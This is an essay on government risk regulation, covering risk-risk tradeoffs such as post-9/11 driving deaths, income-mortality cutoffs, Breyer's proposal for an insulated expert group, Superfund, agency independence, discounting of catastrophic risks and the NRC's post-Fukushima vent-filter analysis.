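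Letting parents reserve the seat next to them for free, unless the flight is full, could reduce the risk in the air without adding to the risk on the roads. The FAA's 1995 report found this far superior to a requirement. It would help fewer families now because planes are fuller. Airlines filled about 73 percent of their seats in 2003 and 83 percent in 2011.

### Road deaths after September 11

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, many Americans stopped flying. In *Out of the Frying Pan into the Fire*, the psychologist Gigerenzer (2006) estimated how many died because they drove instead. His baseline was the average number of fatal crashes for each calendar month from 1996 to 2000, plus nine because early 2001 had been slightly worse. In the 12 months from October 2001, the country had 1,505 more fatal crashes than this baseline. At 1.06 deaths per crash, that is 1,595 deaths, about six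 times the 256 people he counted as killed on the four planes.

The timing supports Gigerenzer's explanation. Before the attacks, traffic on rural interstates was growing by about 1 percent a year. In the three months after the attacks, it was 5.2 percent higher than a year earlier. A year after the attacks, the growth stopped and fatal crashes returned to their earlier level. Gigerenzer acknowledged that his method could not rule out every other explanation.

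In *Driving fatalities after 9/11*, the economists Blalock, Kadiyali and Simon used a statistical model that controlled for time trends, weather, road conditions and other factors. Their estimate changed as they revised it. The Cornell Daily Sun (2005) reported 1,200 deaths from an early draft, another version gives about 2,170, and the article published in 2009 gives as many as 2,300, with 327 a month in late 2001. They calculate that extra driving accounts for only about 185 of those 327, so something else, perhaps stress, made each mile more dangerous.

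Su, Tran, Wirtz and colleagues (2009), in *Driving under the influence (of stress)*, doubted that people had switched to cars. They found no significant national increase in miles driven or traffic deaths in the last three months of 2001. American driving had long grown by about 2.9 percent a year, almost exactly the increase Gigerenzer had found remarkable. In the Northeast, traffic deaths and fatal crashes involving alcohol or drugs did rise significantly, which they attributed to stress near the attacks.

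Gigerenzer and a co-author replied in 2012 that the test of miles driven had used only nine monthly figures and would probably have missed a real effect. Using data for each state, they found that driving had increased by 27 miles per person a month, compared with about 10 in the same months of earlier years. Deaths rose more in states where driving had increased more, rather than in states closer to New York. They make a good case that some people switched to driving and died, but they do not settle whether the total was several hundred or 2,000.

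Travelers in Spain and London reacted differently. Ayton, Murray and Hampton (2019), in *Terrorism, dread risk and bicycle accidents*, recount that Spaniards took fewer trains after the Madrid bombings of 2004 but did not drive more, and road deaths fell. After the London bombings of 2005, they found 7.1 percent fewer Underground journeys than expected, 10.6 percent more cycling and 214 additional cycling casualties, but no increase in car accidents. A regulator can't assume that an American estimate of how many people switch to another form of transport applies elsewhere.

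The American deaths are also weak evidence against regulation, because fear can keep people off planes without any new rule. But some passengers switched to cars because of the security lines, and the resulting deaths do count against the rules. In *Excess Automobile Deaths as a Result of 9/11*, the security writer Schneier (2013) quotes an estimate of 500 or more road deaths a year from the added delays and costs. Visible screening may also have persuaded some frightened people to fly again, so the net effect of the rules could be smaller.

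### Whether costly rules kill by making people poorer

According to another argument, any expensive rule can cause deaths, even if nobody changes how they travel. Customers, workers and shareholders pay for the rule, so they spend less on medical care and safer products. Economists estimate the loss of income that leads to one additional death. A rule that costs more than this per life saved would cause more deaths than it prevents.

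OIRA used this argument in 1992, when it suspended review of a workplace rule on air contaminants because the cost might lead to more deaths than the rule would prevent. Congress called two OIRA analysts to testify. The General Accounting Office then criticized the calculation because nobody had shown that lost income causes early death, even though poverty and early death are correlated.

Estimates of the cutoff differ widely. *The Cost-Per-Life-Saved Cutoff for Safety-Enhancing Regulations* (Lutter, Morrall and Viscusi, 1999) puts it at $15 million. *The Mortality Cost of Expenditures* (Broughel and Viscusi, 2021) puts it between $83.1 million and $133.8 million, with a midpoint of $108.5 million. Inflation explains little of the gap, since $15 million in 1999 was worth about $23 million in 2019.

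The cost of the hypothetical $300 million rule from earlier would lead to 20 deaths a year at the 1999 cutoff and about three at the 2021 midpoint. If the rule prevents 30 deaths, it saves lives on either estimate. If it prevents three, it causes a net loss of 17 lives on the first estimate and roughly breaks even on the second.

The difference comes mainly from how the economists link income to death. The 1999 estimate depends heavily on how risky habits vary with income. For example, poorer people smoke more, and smoking kills many people, so even a modest effect of income on smoking produces many deaths and a low cutoff. But poor schooling can lead to both smoking and low pay. If it does, taking money from people would increase their smoking less than the correlation suggests, and the true cutoff would be higher.

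In an earlier working paper, Broughel and Viscusi (2017), in *Death by Regulation*, raise a similar objection to estimates that rely directly on the correlation between income and mortality, which range from $8 million to $26 million. Illness reduces earnings as well as shortening lives, so these estimates probably blame lost income for some deaths that illness caused. Broughel and Viscusi prefer to calculate the cutoff from what people spend on health:

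Cutoff = VSL ÷ share of each additional dollar that people spend on health

Suppose the value of a statistical life is $10 million and people spend 10 cents less on health for each dollar they lose. They would have to lose $100 million before their health spending fell by $10 million, the amount assumed to save one life. This method avoids confusing illness with poverty, but it leaves out any deaths that lost income causes through stress or bad habits. The cutoff could therefore be lower than Broughel and Viscusi estimate.

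Studies of people who gain or lose money by chance could help show whether income affects mortality, but Broughel and Viscusi report mixed results. One study of Swedish lottery players found that winning reduced the probability of dying, while a later one found no effect on adult mortality. Deaths fell by 2 percent in American counties four or more years after a Native American casino opened. After a change in Social Security law, however, retirees with higher payments died at higher rates. Income may matter more in childhood, or take decades to affect health, and short studies of adults would miss both effects.

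Under the formula, the cutoff is always above the VSL, because people spend only part of each additional dollar on health. Any rule whose cost per life saved is below the VSL therefore passes the mortality test. Adding the induced deaths to a cost-benefit analysis would count the same loss twice, since the cost already includes the health care people give up. The test is useful mainly where a statute forbids an agency to weigh costs against benefits, and even there a cutoff near $100 million would stop only very wasteful rules. Broughel and Viscusi compared the cutoff with average estimates for nine EPA air pollution rules and found that the rules reduced deaths on net, although they doubted some of those estimates.

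### Counting side-benefits too

The legal scholars Samuel Rascoff and Richard Revesz argued in *The Biases of Risk Tradeoff Analysis* (2002) that analysts search for a rule's harmful side effects and overlook the helpful ones, such as reductions in risks the rule was not aimed at. Analysts who count only the harmful side effects will reject some rules that would save lives, even when their numbers are correct.

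EPA's 2011 limits on mercury from power plants show how large side benefits can be. The agency estimated the yearly cost at $9.6 billion and could put a value of only $4 million to $6 million on the benefits of lower mercury. But the equipment that removes mercury also removes fine particles, which cause heart and lung disease. Counting the benefits of reducing those particles raised the total to between $37 billion and $90 billion.

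The argument about lost income can also support regulation. If poverty kills, a rule that prevents illness and keeps people at work should save more lives by raising their incomes. In the child-seat case, Newman and colleagues list several benefits they did not count, including fewer injuries in turbulence and less anxiety for parents. But they also left out nonfatal road injuries, which are about 80 times as common as road deaths, so a fuller count would probably not justify the requirement.

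Defenders of risk-risk analysis reply that a full analysis includes both harmful and beneficial side effects. In the 2003 version of Circular A-4, OIRA, then headed by Graham, told agencies to include both. This answers the objection to the method, but agencies may not follow the instruction evenly. Companies will pay experts to look for harmful side effects of a rule they dislike, while an agency that wants the rule has reason to look for beneficial ones.

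Many environmentalists distrusted this kind of analysis from the start because they feared it would hold back regulation. Esty writes in *What's the Risk in Risk?*, a review of Graham and Wiener's book, that President Clinton's EPA administrator removed risk from the agency's list of guiding principles, reportedly at the urging of environmental leaders. Yet without an estimate of the risk from fine particles, EPA could not have shown that its mercury limits were worth their cost.

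## The case for leaving risk decisions to technical agencies

Cost-benefit review and risk-risk analysis work only if the people doing them look as hard for numbers that weaken the case for a rule as for numbers that support it. Stephen Breyer, a federal appeals judge who joined the Supreme Court in 1994, doubted that Congress or the existing agencies would do this. In *Breaking the Vicious Circle* (1993), he proposed giving the job to a small group of career officials with some protection from political pressure.

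### Breyer's vicious circle

Agencies often spend heavily to remove the last traces of a risk, a habit that Breyer calls tunnel vision. In one example from his own court, EPA wanted a company to spend another $9.3 million on a waste site in New Hampshire. The company had already agreed to make the soil clean enough for children to eat it 70 days a year without harm, and the extra work would have raised that to 245 days. Williams points out in his review *Breaking the Vicious Circle* that no children lived nearby and that at least half of the chemicals would have dispersed by 2000.

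Breyer also thought that agencies chose which risks to tackle almost at random. In 1990 EPA's scientific advisers compared public and expert views of various risks. The public worried a great deal about industrial water pollution and little about radon, while the experts ranked them the other way round. Agencies also overlooked the effects of their own rules. Zubler's review *Breaking the Vicious Circle* (1994) describes Breyer's example of sewage rules that would save one life every five years but cause two cancer deaths every year by increasing incineration.

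Breyer supports these complaints with a table of rules' costs per life saved, which run as high as $5.7 trillion. The table draws on Morrall's work, so it shares many of the weaknesses Heinzerling identified. The New Hampshire and sewage examples do not depend on the table.

He blames the waste on a circle of public alarm, congressional reaction and scientific uncertainty. Alarm can start from coincidence. The country had about 26,000 waste dumps, and roughly half of all places have above-average cancer rates, so thousands of dumps will be in those places by chance. People who hear about a few of them will suspect that the dumps and the cancer are connected.

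Congress then responds one statute at a time, and each committee tends to think its own subject is the most urgent. Some statutes ban a practice if the agency misses a deadline for regulating it. Legislators also get better publicity from accusing an agency of being too lenient than too strict, so officials have a reason to be strict even when the statute gives them a choice.

The agency has to write its rule with poor data. To estimate a cancer risk, it usually gives rodents a very high dose and assumes that risk falls in proportion to dose. If a dose causes cancer in 50 of 100 mice, the agency assumes that a thousandth of that dose, adjusted for body size, would cause it in 50 of 100,000 people. Other possible assumptions can give very different estimates. For aflatoxin, a poison from mold on peanuts and grain, two plausible models give risks that differ by a factor of 40,000.

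Any standard the agency chooses looks subjective. People become more suspicious, lobbies argue that it is too weak, and Congress demands stricter rules. Those rules cost more and often achieve little, which lowers public trust further and makes the next scare harder to calm.

### The group he proposed

Breyer saw little hope of teaching the public to judge tiny probabilities, and he accepted that Congress should respond to voters. He concentrated on the agencies instead. Civil servants would follow a new career path through several of them and learn how each handles risk. Experienced officials from this path would then form a small central group, much like OIRA and within the same budget office, but with more authority and scientific expertise. Rachel's Hazardous Waste News' *Judge Breyer's Prescription for Risk* (1994), a hostile account by the environmental activist Peter Montague, lists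 five features of the group:

| Feature | Purpose |
|---|---|
| A defined mission | Build a consistent system for regulating risk and set priorities |
| Power across agencies | Move money from toxic waste, for example, to vaccination or prenatal care |
| Political insulation | Withstand pressure from the public, Congress and other political sources |
| Prestige | Attract capable staff |
| Authority | Get results from agencies that might otherwise ignore it |

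The group could declare some risks too small to regulate and develop better models for estimating the rest. Breyer suggested it might also judge whether rules were arbitrary, as courts do. His precedents were France's Conseil d'État, an elite body that reviews the lawfulness of government acts, and the American armed forces, which had kept the public's confidence while other institutions lost it. He expected trust in the group to grow slowly as people saw that it was fair and competent.

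Many people disliked the idea of insulated experts. At Breyer's confirmation hearings, Senator Joseph Biden called him "presumptuous and elitist". Breyer had already argued in the book that a single group would make democratic control easier, because it would reduce many scattered decisions to a few policy choices and publish its criteria. That would help people see what the government was doing, but the group's insulation from the public would make it harder for them to change it.

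A more practical problem with the plan to move money is that private companies pay for much of the regulation Breyer criticized, as the legal scholar McGarity observed in *Could Justice Breyer Be Hazardous to Our Health*. If EPA had dropped its demand in New Hampshire, the company would have kept the $9.3 million, and no child would have been vaccinated as a result. To spend that money on vaccines, Congress would have had to tax the company, and Breyer doubted Congress's ability to set such priorities.

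Williams, himself a federal appeals judge, admired Breyer's diagnosis but thought it left out interest groups almost completely. A company that profits from a wasteful rule will keep lobbying for it no matter how accurate the risk estimates are, and Williams doubted that even a brilliant staff could neutralize such lobbying. One part of Breyer's plan, adding scientists to OIRA, requires much less faith in the staff's independence. OIRA has no scientists in many of the fields that major rules concern, and an essay from the Center for Progressive Reform supports adding them.

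### What Superfund shows about specialists

The case for delegation depends on specialists making fewer mistakes about risk than the public does. In *Probability Neglect*, Sunstein gives a reason to expect this. Experts mostly care about the number of lives at stake, which they cannot estimate without considering probability. Toxic waste cleanup is a good test because the public greatly fears toxic waste and the EPA employs specialists to assess it.

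The scare at Love Canal led Congress to pass the Superfund law in December 1980. It lets EPA clean up dangerous sites and recover the cost from the companies responsible, or order those companies to do the work. (The fear at Love Canal may not have been entirely mistaken. Austin and colleagues reported in 2011 that babies born beside the canal before the evacuation were premature somewhat more often than expected.)

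In 1986 Congress told EPA to pursue permanent remedies and meet strict standards at Superfund sites. According to The Wilson Quarterly's *Superfund Waste*, Congress wanted to stop the Reagan administration from favoring polluters. Viscusi and Hamilton (1996) report in *Cleaning Up Superfund* that the average cleanup cost $25.7 million by the mid-1990s.

Hamilton and Viscusi (1999), in *How costly is "clean"?*, found that cleanup would prevent fewer than 0.1 cases of cancer at most of the 150 sites they studied. At the average cleanup cost, preventing 0.1 cases comes to $257 million per case. EPA had focused on the risk to an individual exposed at the site, though people lived on only 14 of the 150.

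These results are weak evidence against the specialists, because EPA was carrying out a strict law. Judging the officials requires looking at how they used their discretion. Viscusi and Hamilton (1999) did this in *Are Risk Regulators Rational?*, using original data on decisions at 130 sites. They tested whether efficiency, biases in judging risk or political factors best explained how much risk EPA allowed to remain and how much it spent per case of cancer prevented.

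Biases and politics largely explained the level of risk that EPA officials chose as their target. Their decisions were consistent with the availability heuristic and with anchoring, a bias in which a starting number pulls the final judgment toward it. The officials also treated risks to people who might one day live on a site like risks to people already there. In effect, they ignored the probability that anyone would move in, which closely resembles the error that specialists are supposed to correct. Political factors also affected the cost per case of cancer prevented, most strongly in the least efficient cleanups.

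The political findings support Breyer's call to insulate risk decisions from politics. The findings on bias count against his confidence in experts, although a study of past decisions cannot easily separate an official's own bias from public pressure that the data do not capture. Such a study also does not show that ordinary citizens would have chosen better. EPA also considered cost. Gupta, Van Houtven and Cropper studied decisions at more than 100 Superfund sites and found that EPA preferred permanent solutions but limited the extra cost it would accept for them. At larger sites, it would accept up to $40 million more to incinerate contaminated soil rather than contain it.

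Experiments can isolate bias better. In *Biased Policy Professionals* (2019), Sheheryar Banuri, Stefan Dercon and Varun Gauri tested staff at the World Bank and Britain's Department for International Development. The staff's choices changed when the researchers described the same outcomes as losses instead of gains, and money already spent on a project made them more willing to continue it. The staff also interpreted a table of figures, which the researchers presented to some as results for a skin cream and to others as evidence on minimum wages. They made more mistakes with the minimum wage version, and their political views predicted the mistakes. The staff worked in development, not safety regulation, but their jobs, like regulators', required impartial use of evidence. In a further experiment, discussion with colleagues reduced some of the biases, which is a point in favor of having a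 small group decide together.

Experts' views of risk also vary with their employer. Nancy Kraus, Torbjörn Malmfors and Paul Slovic found in a 1992 survey that toxicologists in industry considered chemicals less dangerous than their colleagues in universities or government did. The toxicologists also disagreed widely about whether animal tests predict harm to people. Industry may influence its scientists, or it may attract scientists who already think chemicals are safe. Either way, a group's conclusions will depend partly on who chooses its members, and protecting members from politicians once they are appointed will not change that.

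McGarity accused Breyer of this kind of selection, writing that he relied almost entirely on scientists who thought chemical risks were small, many of whom worked for regulated industries or took money from them. McGarity also defended erring on the side of safety because it could prevent disasters such as thalidomide, even if agencies sometimes restricted harmless chemicals. Science can't determine how many needless restrictions are worth accepting to prevent one such disaster. Montague therefore saw the guesses that fill gaps in the data as political judgments, which Breyer would hand to people nobody elected.

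Still, written risk estimates make experts' mistakes easier to find than those of a frightened town meeting, which produces no such estimates. Outside researchers could measure the waste in Superfund because EPA had estimated the risks at its sites.

### Whether public fear is a mistake

Sunstein's book *Laws of Fear* recommends giving experts more authority so that irrational fear has less influence on law. In a post on the blog Balkinization (2005), Kahan says Sunstein sees people as "irrational weighers", who try to weigh costs and benefits but do it badly. When the public disagrees with experts about a danger, it may be wrong about the facts. But Kahan, Slovic and colleagues, who reviewed the book in *Fear of Democracy* (2006), think many of these disagreements are really about values.

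Kahan and his co-authors argue that people come to believe what fits their idea of a good society, a tendency they call cultural cognition. Someone who dislikes inequality and distrusts business will readily believe that factories are poisoning a river, while someone who admires private enterprise will readily believe that the danger is exaggerated. In arguments about guns, some people fear accidents and murders, while others fear being unable to defend themselves. An official who decides such a dispute by calculation also takes a side in the disagreement about values, often without saying so.

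Braman and his co-authors concede that the best defense of Sunstein's plan may be that cost-benefit analysis by experts could keep a bitter fight over competing ways of life out of the law. They would prefer procedures that respond to the public while respecting different worldviews, but they say these would be difficult to design.

Sunstein (2006), in *Misfearing*, replied that people fear some things too much and neglect others because of the limits of human reasoning. He regards cultural cognition as largely a product of those limits, so he would give the resulting beliefs no more weight than other mistakes. Kahan and Slovic (2006), in *Cultural Evaluations of Risk*, answered that worldviews influence experts too, and that a democracy cannot dismiss the public's beliefs as a failure of reasoning.

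The two sides are partly answering different questions. Kahan's theory mainly explains why people hold a belief, and a belief can come from someone's values and still be false. A chemist can test residents' claim that the river contains poison, but the test cannot refute their claim that no company should expose them to any risk without their consent. Sunstein allows for this second kind of claim. He wrote in 2002 that ordinary people sometimes care, rationally, about values that experts disregard, and that his criticism applied when people focused on how bad an outcome was and ignored its likelihood.

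Giving people the correct probability does not easily distinguish those who neglect probability from those who object to the risk on principle, because both will go on demanding a rule. A better experiment would keep the probability the same and separately vary how vividly the harm is described and who imposes the risk. If people are neglecting probability, the vivid description should frighten almost everyone more. If they are objecting because of their values, who imposes the risk should matter more, and people with different worldviews should react in different directions. The researchers could then show everyone what the rule would cost and how many lives the money could save elsewhere. People who had made a mistake should often change their minds, but most of those with a considered objection should not.

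Two of Kahan's later studies come close to the first part of this test. In 2009 he and his colleagues gave Americans balanced information about nanotechnology, a subject most of them knew little about. People with different worldviews then disagreed more about its risks than similar people who had received no information. In 2012 another team he led found that the people best at science and arithmetic were the most divided over climate change. If simple ignorance explained these disagreements, people with more information or skill should have disagreed less. But opposing beliefs about the dangers of nanotechnology cannot all be right, so the studies don't show that lawmakers should defer to them. Both studies also concern subjects on which worldviews plausibly differ, and they provide little evidence about a fear that almost everyone shares, such as the fear of flying after a crash.

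### How independent American agencies still are

Breyer wanted judges as well as politicians to leave technical questions to specialists. Sunstein (2014), in *From Technocrat to Democrat*, traces this view to a 1978 essay in which Breyer warned that strict judicial review would delay nuclear power plants and so encourage coal plants. Breyer cited an estimate that coal plants caused seven to twelve times as many deaths as nuclear plants.

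From 1984, the *Chevron* doctrine required courts to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Breyer found the doctrine too simple, but he voted to uphold agencies' readings in 82 percent of the cases Sunstein and a co-author counted, more than any other justice. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), two years after Breyer retired. Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means, though they may consider the agency's view. They still generally defer to agencies on technical facts, and Congress can still explicitly give an agency discretion. The change therefore affects what an agency may regulate more than how it estimates a risk.

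The White House has also taken more control of independent commissions. Executive Order 14215 brought them under OIRA review in 2025. It also required them to consult the White House on their priorities, let the budget director adjust their spending, and bound their staff to the legal interpretations of the president and the attorney general. It exempted the Federal Reserve's monetary policy.

The Supreme Court then removed the main legal protection for the people who run such commissions. For decades, statutes had allowed the president to dismiss commissioners only for a reason such as neglect of duty, and the Court had accepted this limit for the Federal Trade Commission in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935). On June 29, 2026, it overruled that decision six to three in *Trump v. Slaughter*. The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president,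 who must therefore be able to remove agency heads who exercise it. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can now probably dismiss the members of dozens of commissions without cause.

The Federal Reserve is an exception. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Court upheld the protection of the Reserve's governors in *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day. *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (Bomboy, 2026) describes a narrower ruling that the administration had failed to let the governor argue her case before dismissing her.

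*Slaughter* also calls into question the reasoning behind many existing agencies. Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) notes that Congress created them assuming they would have some independence from the White House. Justice Gorsuch and the dissenters suggested that Congress might not otherwise have given them such broad powers. Congress could take some of those powers back, but Gorsuch thought a president would probably veto the attempt.

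The decision would have weakened Breyer's proposed group less than it weakens a commission, because he wanted to put the group in the president's budget office. The group would have depended on its staff's career protections, which are weaker than they were. The Court did not decide whether the president can directly dismiss lower-ranking officers, and the Congressional Research Service says the ruling may have implications for civil servants' job security. President Trump's Executive Order 14171 (2025) had already revived a plan to remove the usual protections from career officials who influence policy, which would likely include those who set the government's priorities on risk.

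OIRA now reviews the independent commissions as well as ordinary agencies, which brings it closer to the powers Breyer wanted. It can impose consistent analysis on more of the government, but it has less protection from a president who wants a particular answer. Presidents respond to scares too, as Carter did when he ordered the second relocation at Love Canal within days of the hostage-taking.

Congress can still use procedural rules to make an agency harder to rush. It could require a quorum, or a supermajority that includes at least one member of the minority party, and could apply these requirements to any new commission, including those proposed for AI. A supermajority requirement would stop a president's appointees from adopting a regulation on their own after a frightening event. But it would also let a few members block a regulation against a real danger, and a quorum requirement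 would let the Senate stop the agency from acting at all by refusing to confirm enough members.

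## The objection that review discounts rare catastrophes

Quorum and supermajority rules stop an agency from acting rashly, but when a disaster has never happened before, the greater danger may be that no agency acts at all. Critics say American review adds to this danger because OIRA reviews only what agencies propose, harms without a dollar value tend to drop out of the total, courts let agencies ignore some remote disasters, and discounting shrinks losses far in the future.

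### Nobody reviews a decision to do nothing

The legal scholar Livermore (2022), in *Catastrophic Risk Review*, argues that the main problem is procedural. An agency decides what to work on before its economists and OIRA compare costs with benefits. Lawsuits, congressional hearings, petitions, the president's program and the latest accident influence that decision, but cost-benefit analysis has no formal part in it. OIRA can stop a rule that costs too much, but it seldom considers worthwhile rules that no agency has written.

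This would matter less if agencies regulated everything they could, as some economists expected. William Niskanen argued that agency heads seek ever larger budgets and mandates. If so, review would only need to cut back the excess. Livermore calls this a caricature. Officials' pay does not rise with their agency's budget, a larger mandate brings more hostile oversight, and some appointees want to shrink the agency they run. The law also makes action harder than inaction. A new rule has to survive a lawsuit, but courts rarely order an agency to act, and they defer heavily to an agency that turns down a petition for a rule.

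Catastrophic risks are especially likely to be neglected under this arrangement. Often no agency is responsible for them. EPA took the lead on greenhouse gases, but in 2022 Livermore saw no agency playing that role for advanced AI or bioengineering. Most potential victims also have no vote in American elections, because they live abroad or have not been born. And politicians think in years or decades. If the chance of an asteroid strike is one in a million each year, the chance over a decade is only 1 in 100,000, but over 50,000 years it is about 5 percent.

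Livermore concedes that psychology can lead people to neglect some dangers and overestimate others. They may avoid thinking about nuclear war because it makes them feel distressed and helpless, but they also overestimate dangers that they dread or have seen in films. This complicates the case for calming the public. If OIRA rarely starts rules, public fear is one of the few things that prompts them, and a government that succeeded in calming people might never write some rules it needed.

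Under John Graham, in the George W. Bush administration, OIRA sent agencies a dozen "prompt letters" on its own initiative asking for action, and one helped bring about the labeling of trans fat in food. The letters Livermore describes concerned ordinary hazards such as car crashes and heart attacks, and he proposes that OIRA search regularly for catastrophic risks worth reducing.

He does not estimate how many worthwhile rules agencies have failed to write, and probably no one could. But his account of the procedure fits what others have found. Phillips-Robins (2022), in *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis*, reports that Congress explicitly requires about a third of regulations and that most of the others are routine updates. He knew of no public cost-benefit assessment that tried to value pandemic mitigation, the prevention of bioterrorism or the control of hostile AI.

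### Harms without a price

Agencies must consider effects they cannot quantify, but in practice people compare total benefits with total costs, and neither total includes effects without a number.

Analysts measure climate damage with the social cost of carbon, an estimate of the harm from one additional ton of carbon dioxide. In 2023 EPA put it at about $190. The first Trump administration had used a figure of only a few dollars, mainly because it counted only damage inside the United States and discounted future damage more heavily. Even the higher estimates may be too low, since some of the models that federal agencies have used leave out extreme outcomes, as Phillips-Robins points out.

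The second Trump administration has largely stopped estimating climate damage in dollars. In May 2025 OIRA told agencies not to put a dollar value on greenhouse gas emissions unless a statute plainly required it. In February 2026 EPA repealed its 2009 finding that these gases endanger public health and welfare, and the vehicle standards that depended on it. EPA claimed the repeal would save more than $1.3 trillion but put no dollar value on the additional warming. Under this approach, the counted climate benefit of a rule that prevents 10 million tons of emissions falls from $1.9 billion to zero, even though the rule prevents the same amount of warming.

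The administration argues that the estimates are too uncertain to use. They are very uncertain, but that does not justify treating the damage as zero. After the government declined to value carbon in a fuel economy rule, a federal appeals court said in *Center for Biological Diversity v. NHTSA* (2008) that estimates varied but the value was "certainly not zero". An agency that distrusts a single figure can publish a range, or work out how large the benefit would have to be to justify the cost.

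This example only partly supports the critics. Economists had produced a number, but officials chose to stop using it, and better methods for valuing catastrophes would not have prevented that choice.

### What courts let agencies leave out

In the 1970s the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) told its licensing boards to assume that no buried nuclear waste would escape once a repository had been sealed. The commission admitted that an earthquake, a meteor strike or human digging might let water in, which could then carry radioactive material to the surface. An appeals court ruled that the boards had to be able to consider this uncertainty.

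The Supreme Court reversed that ruling by eight votes to none. Justice O'Connor (1983) gave three reasons in *Baltimore Gas & Electric Company v. Natural Resources Defense Council*. The commission had made the assumption for a limited purpose and was not using it to choose a site. It had balanced the assumption with a pessimistic one, that all the radioactive gases in the fuel would escape before the repository was sealed. And judges should generally defer most when an agency makes predictions "at the frontiers of science".

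Phillips-Robins writes that the Supreme Court has let agencies round small, uncertain risks of disaster down to zero in some circumstances. That is a fair reading of this case, but the circumstances were narrow. The commission had studied the risk and published its doubts, and nobody in the case seriously disputed that a leak was unlikely. O'Connor also agreed that an agency must let all significant environmental risks affect its decision.

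The commission's more consequential mistake was expecting a repository to be built at all. The United States still has none for spent fuel from commercial reactors, so the fuel has accumulated at the plants. In *New York v. NRC* (2012), an appeals court told the commission to consider what would happen if nobody ever built one. It also ruled that the commission could not dismiss fires in fuel storage pools as unlikely without examining their consequences, unless the probability was effectively zero.

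Critics also cite the mule deer case, *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), in which Justice Stevens wrote for a unanimous Court that agencies need not analyze the worst case. The law journal article *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council and the New "Worst Case Analysis" Regulation* notes that five weeks before the decision, the *Exxon Valdez* had struck a reef in Alaska and spilled more than ten million gallons of oil, which overwhelmed the cleanup. Under the old worst-case rule, an appeals court had required an agency to analyze the total loss of a tanker's cargo before approving an oil port.

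Still, the rule the Court upheld covered unlikely disasters for which there was credible evidence. The critics have a stronger case now than in 1989, because the White House withdrew that rule in 2025 with the rest of its general regulations on impact statements. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, decided the same year, the Supreme Court also told judges to defer substantially to agencies about what an impact statement must cover.

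### Losses in the distant future

To find the present value of a future loss, an analyst divides it by (1 + discount rate) once for every year until it occurs. The table applies this to a loss of $1 trillion:

| When the loss occurs | At 2 percent | At 3 percent | At 7 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| In 10 years | $820 billion | $744 billion | $508 billion |
| In 100 years | $138 billion | $52 billion | $1.2 billion |

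At a discount rate of 7 percent, an agency could not justify spending even $2 billion today to prevent a certain loss of $1 trillion a century from now, but at 2 percent it could justify spending up to $138 billion. The 2003 version of Circular A-4, now back in force, lets agencies add a calculation at a rate below its standard ones when a rule affects future generations.

The economist Martin Weitzman showed in 1998 that uncertainty about the right discount rate is a reason to use a low one for distant losses. If 2 percent and 7 percent are equally likely to be correct, the average present value of the loss in 100 years is about $70 billion. A single rate of 2.7 percent would give the same result, while the midpoint of 4.5 percent would give only $12 billion. The lower rate largely determines the average because the higher one adds almost nothing to it.

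Discounting is a serious objection for climate change and nuclear waste, but it matters much less for a disaster that people expect within ten years, such as a pandemic or an accident with advanced AI. Lowering the discount rate from 7 percent to 2 percent raises the present value of a loss in ten years by only about 60 percent, and estimates of the probability of such disasters often differ by much more than that.

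### How the nuclear regulator tests new requirements

In March 2011 a tsunami cut off power at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. Pressure built inside the containments, the structures meant to keep radioactive material in, as workers struggled to open the vents, and hydrogen explosions followed. The American response is a good test of the critics' objection because the accident had already put the subject on the agenda and the regulator published its calculations.

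The NRC calls a new requirement for an existing plant a backfit. If the commission finds that a backfit is necessary for "adequate protection" of the public, it must impose the requirement without considering cost. Any other backfit must increase safety substantially, and by enough to justify the cost.

For the first of these tests, the staff rely partly on safety goals that the commission adopted in 1986. A nuclear plant should not add more than 0.1 percent to a nearby resident's risk of dying in an accident or to their risk of dying of cancer. Because the goals cover only an individual's risk of death, a plant could meet both and still be capable of an accident that forced millions of people from their homes but killed few of them.

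### Filters on containment vents

The United States had 31 reactors with containments similar to those at Fukushima. In the NRC's 2012 *Evaluation of Options*, the staff compared two improvements. One was a stronger vent that would still work during a meltdown. The other added a filter to trap radioactive material before it left the vent.

The staff assumed that an accident in which the vent would matter had a yearly probability of 2 in 100,000 at each reactor. They estimated the radiation that people within 50 miles would receive and added up everyone's doses in a unit called the person-rem. After allowing for the low probability of an accident, they found that the filtered vent would prevent an average of 8.2 person-rem a year. They valued each at $2,000, assumed the reactor would run for another 25 years, and discounted at 3 percent:

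Health benefit = 8.2 × $2,000 × (1 − e^(−0.03 × 25)) ÷ 0.03 ≈ $290,000

The other benefits were also small:

| Per reactor | Stronger vent | Vent with filter |
|---|---|---|
| Public health | $150,000 | $290,000 |
| Workers' health | $11,000 | $19,000 |
| Property outside the plant | $348,000 | $600,000 |
| Property at the plant | $268,000 | $430,000 |
| Total benefit | $0.8 million | $1.3 million |
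| Total cost | $2.0 million | $16.1 million |

Both the stronger vent and the filtered vent failed the cost-benefit test. If accidents were ten times as likely, the stronger vent would pass easily, but the filtered vent's costs would still exceed its benefits by $2.7 million. The cost may also have been higher, since Power Magazine reported other estimates of $30 million or more for the equipment.

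The staff nevertheless recommended filters, arguing that the calculation left out important considerations such as uncertainty about how a meltdown would unfold, better control of hydrogen, and the value of a barrier that works when others fail. Some foreign plants had installed filters after the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. The commissioners were wary of the staff's reasoning and, according to NRC meeting instructions, asked for a list of earlier cases in which the staff had used such arguments to justify a change that failed the numerical test.

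ENR's *NRC Moves on a Post-Fukushima Recommendation* reports that in March 2013 the commissioners ordered the stronger vents and gave the staff a year to prepare the technical case for a rule on filters. According to *NRC commissioners vote down their staff recommendation*, by the anti-nuclear group Beyond Nuclear, only the chairwoman, Allison Macfarlane, wanted to order filters at once. Three commissioners preferred the slower process of writing a rule, and one voted against the order.

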